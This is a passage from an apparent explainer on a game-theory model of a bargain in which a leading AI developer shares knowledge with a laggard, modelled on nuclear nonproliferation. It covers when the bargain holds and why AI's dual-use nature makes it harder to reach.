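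This bargain works only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In a high-stakes example from *The IAEA Solution*, it holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. The bargain can survive some cheating, since a large secret programme would probably be visible and a small one would not threaten the leader.

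Such a bargain may be harder to reach for AI than for nuclear energy. A power station and a bomb are separate products, but a better training method can improve both a medical AI system and one that designs weapons. Sharing useful AI knowledge could therefore help the laggard develop the technology it promised to give up. In the model, the leader also still builds transformative AI first and keeps the last discovery for itself. A laggard that expected the leader to use that AI to conquer it would also want a share of control, or would keep racing.
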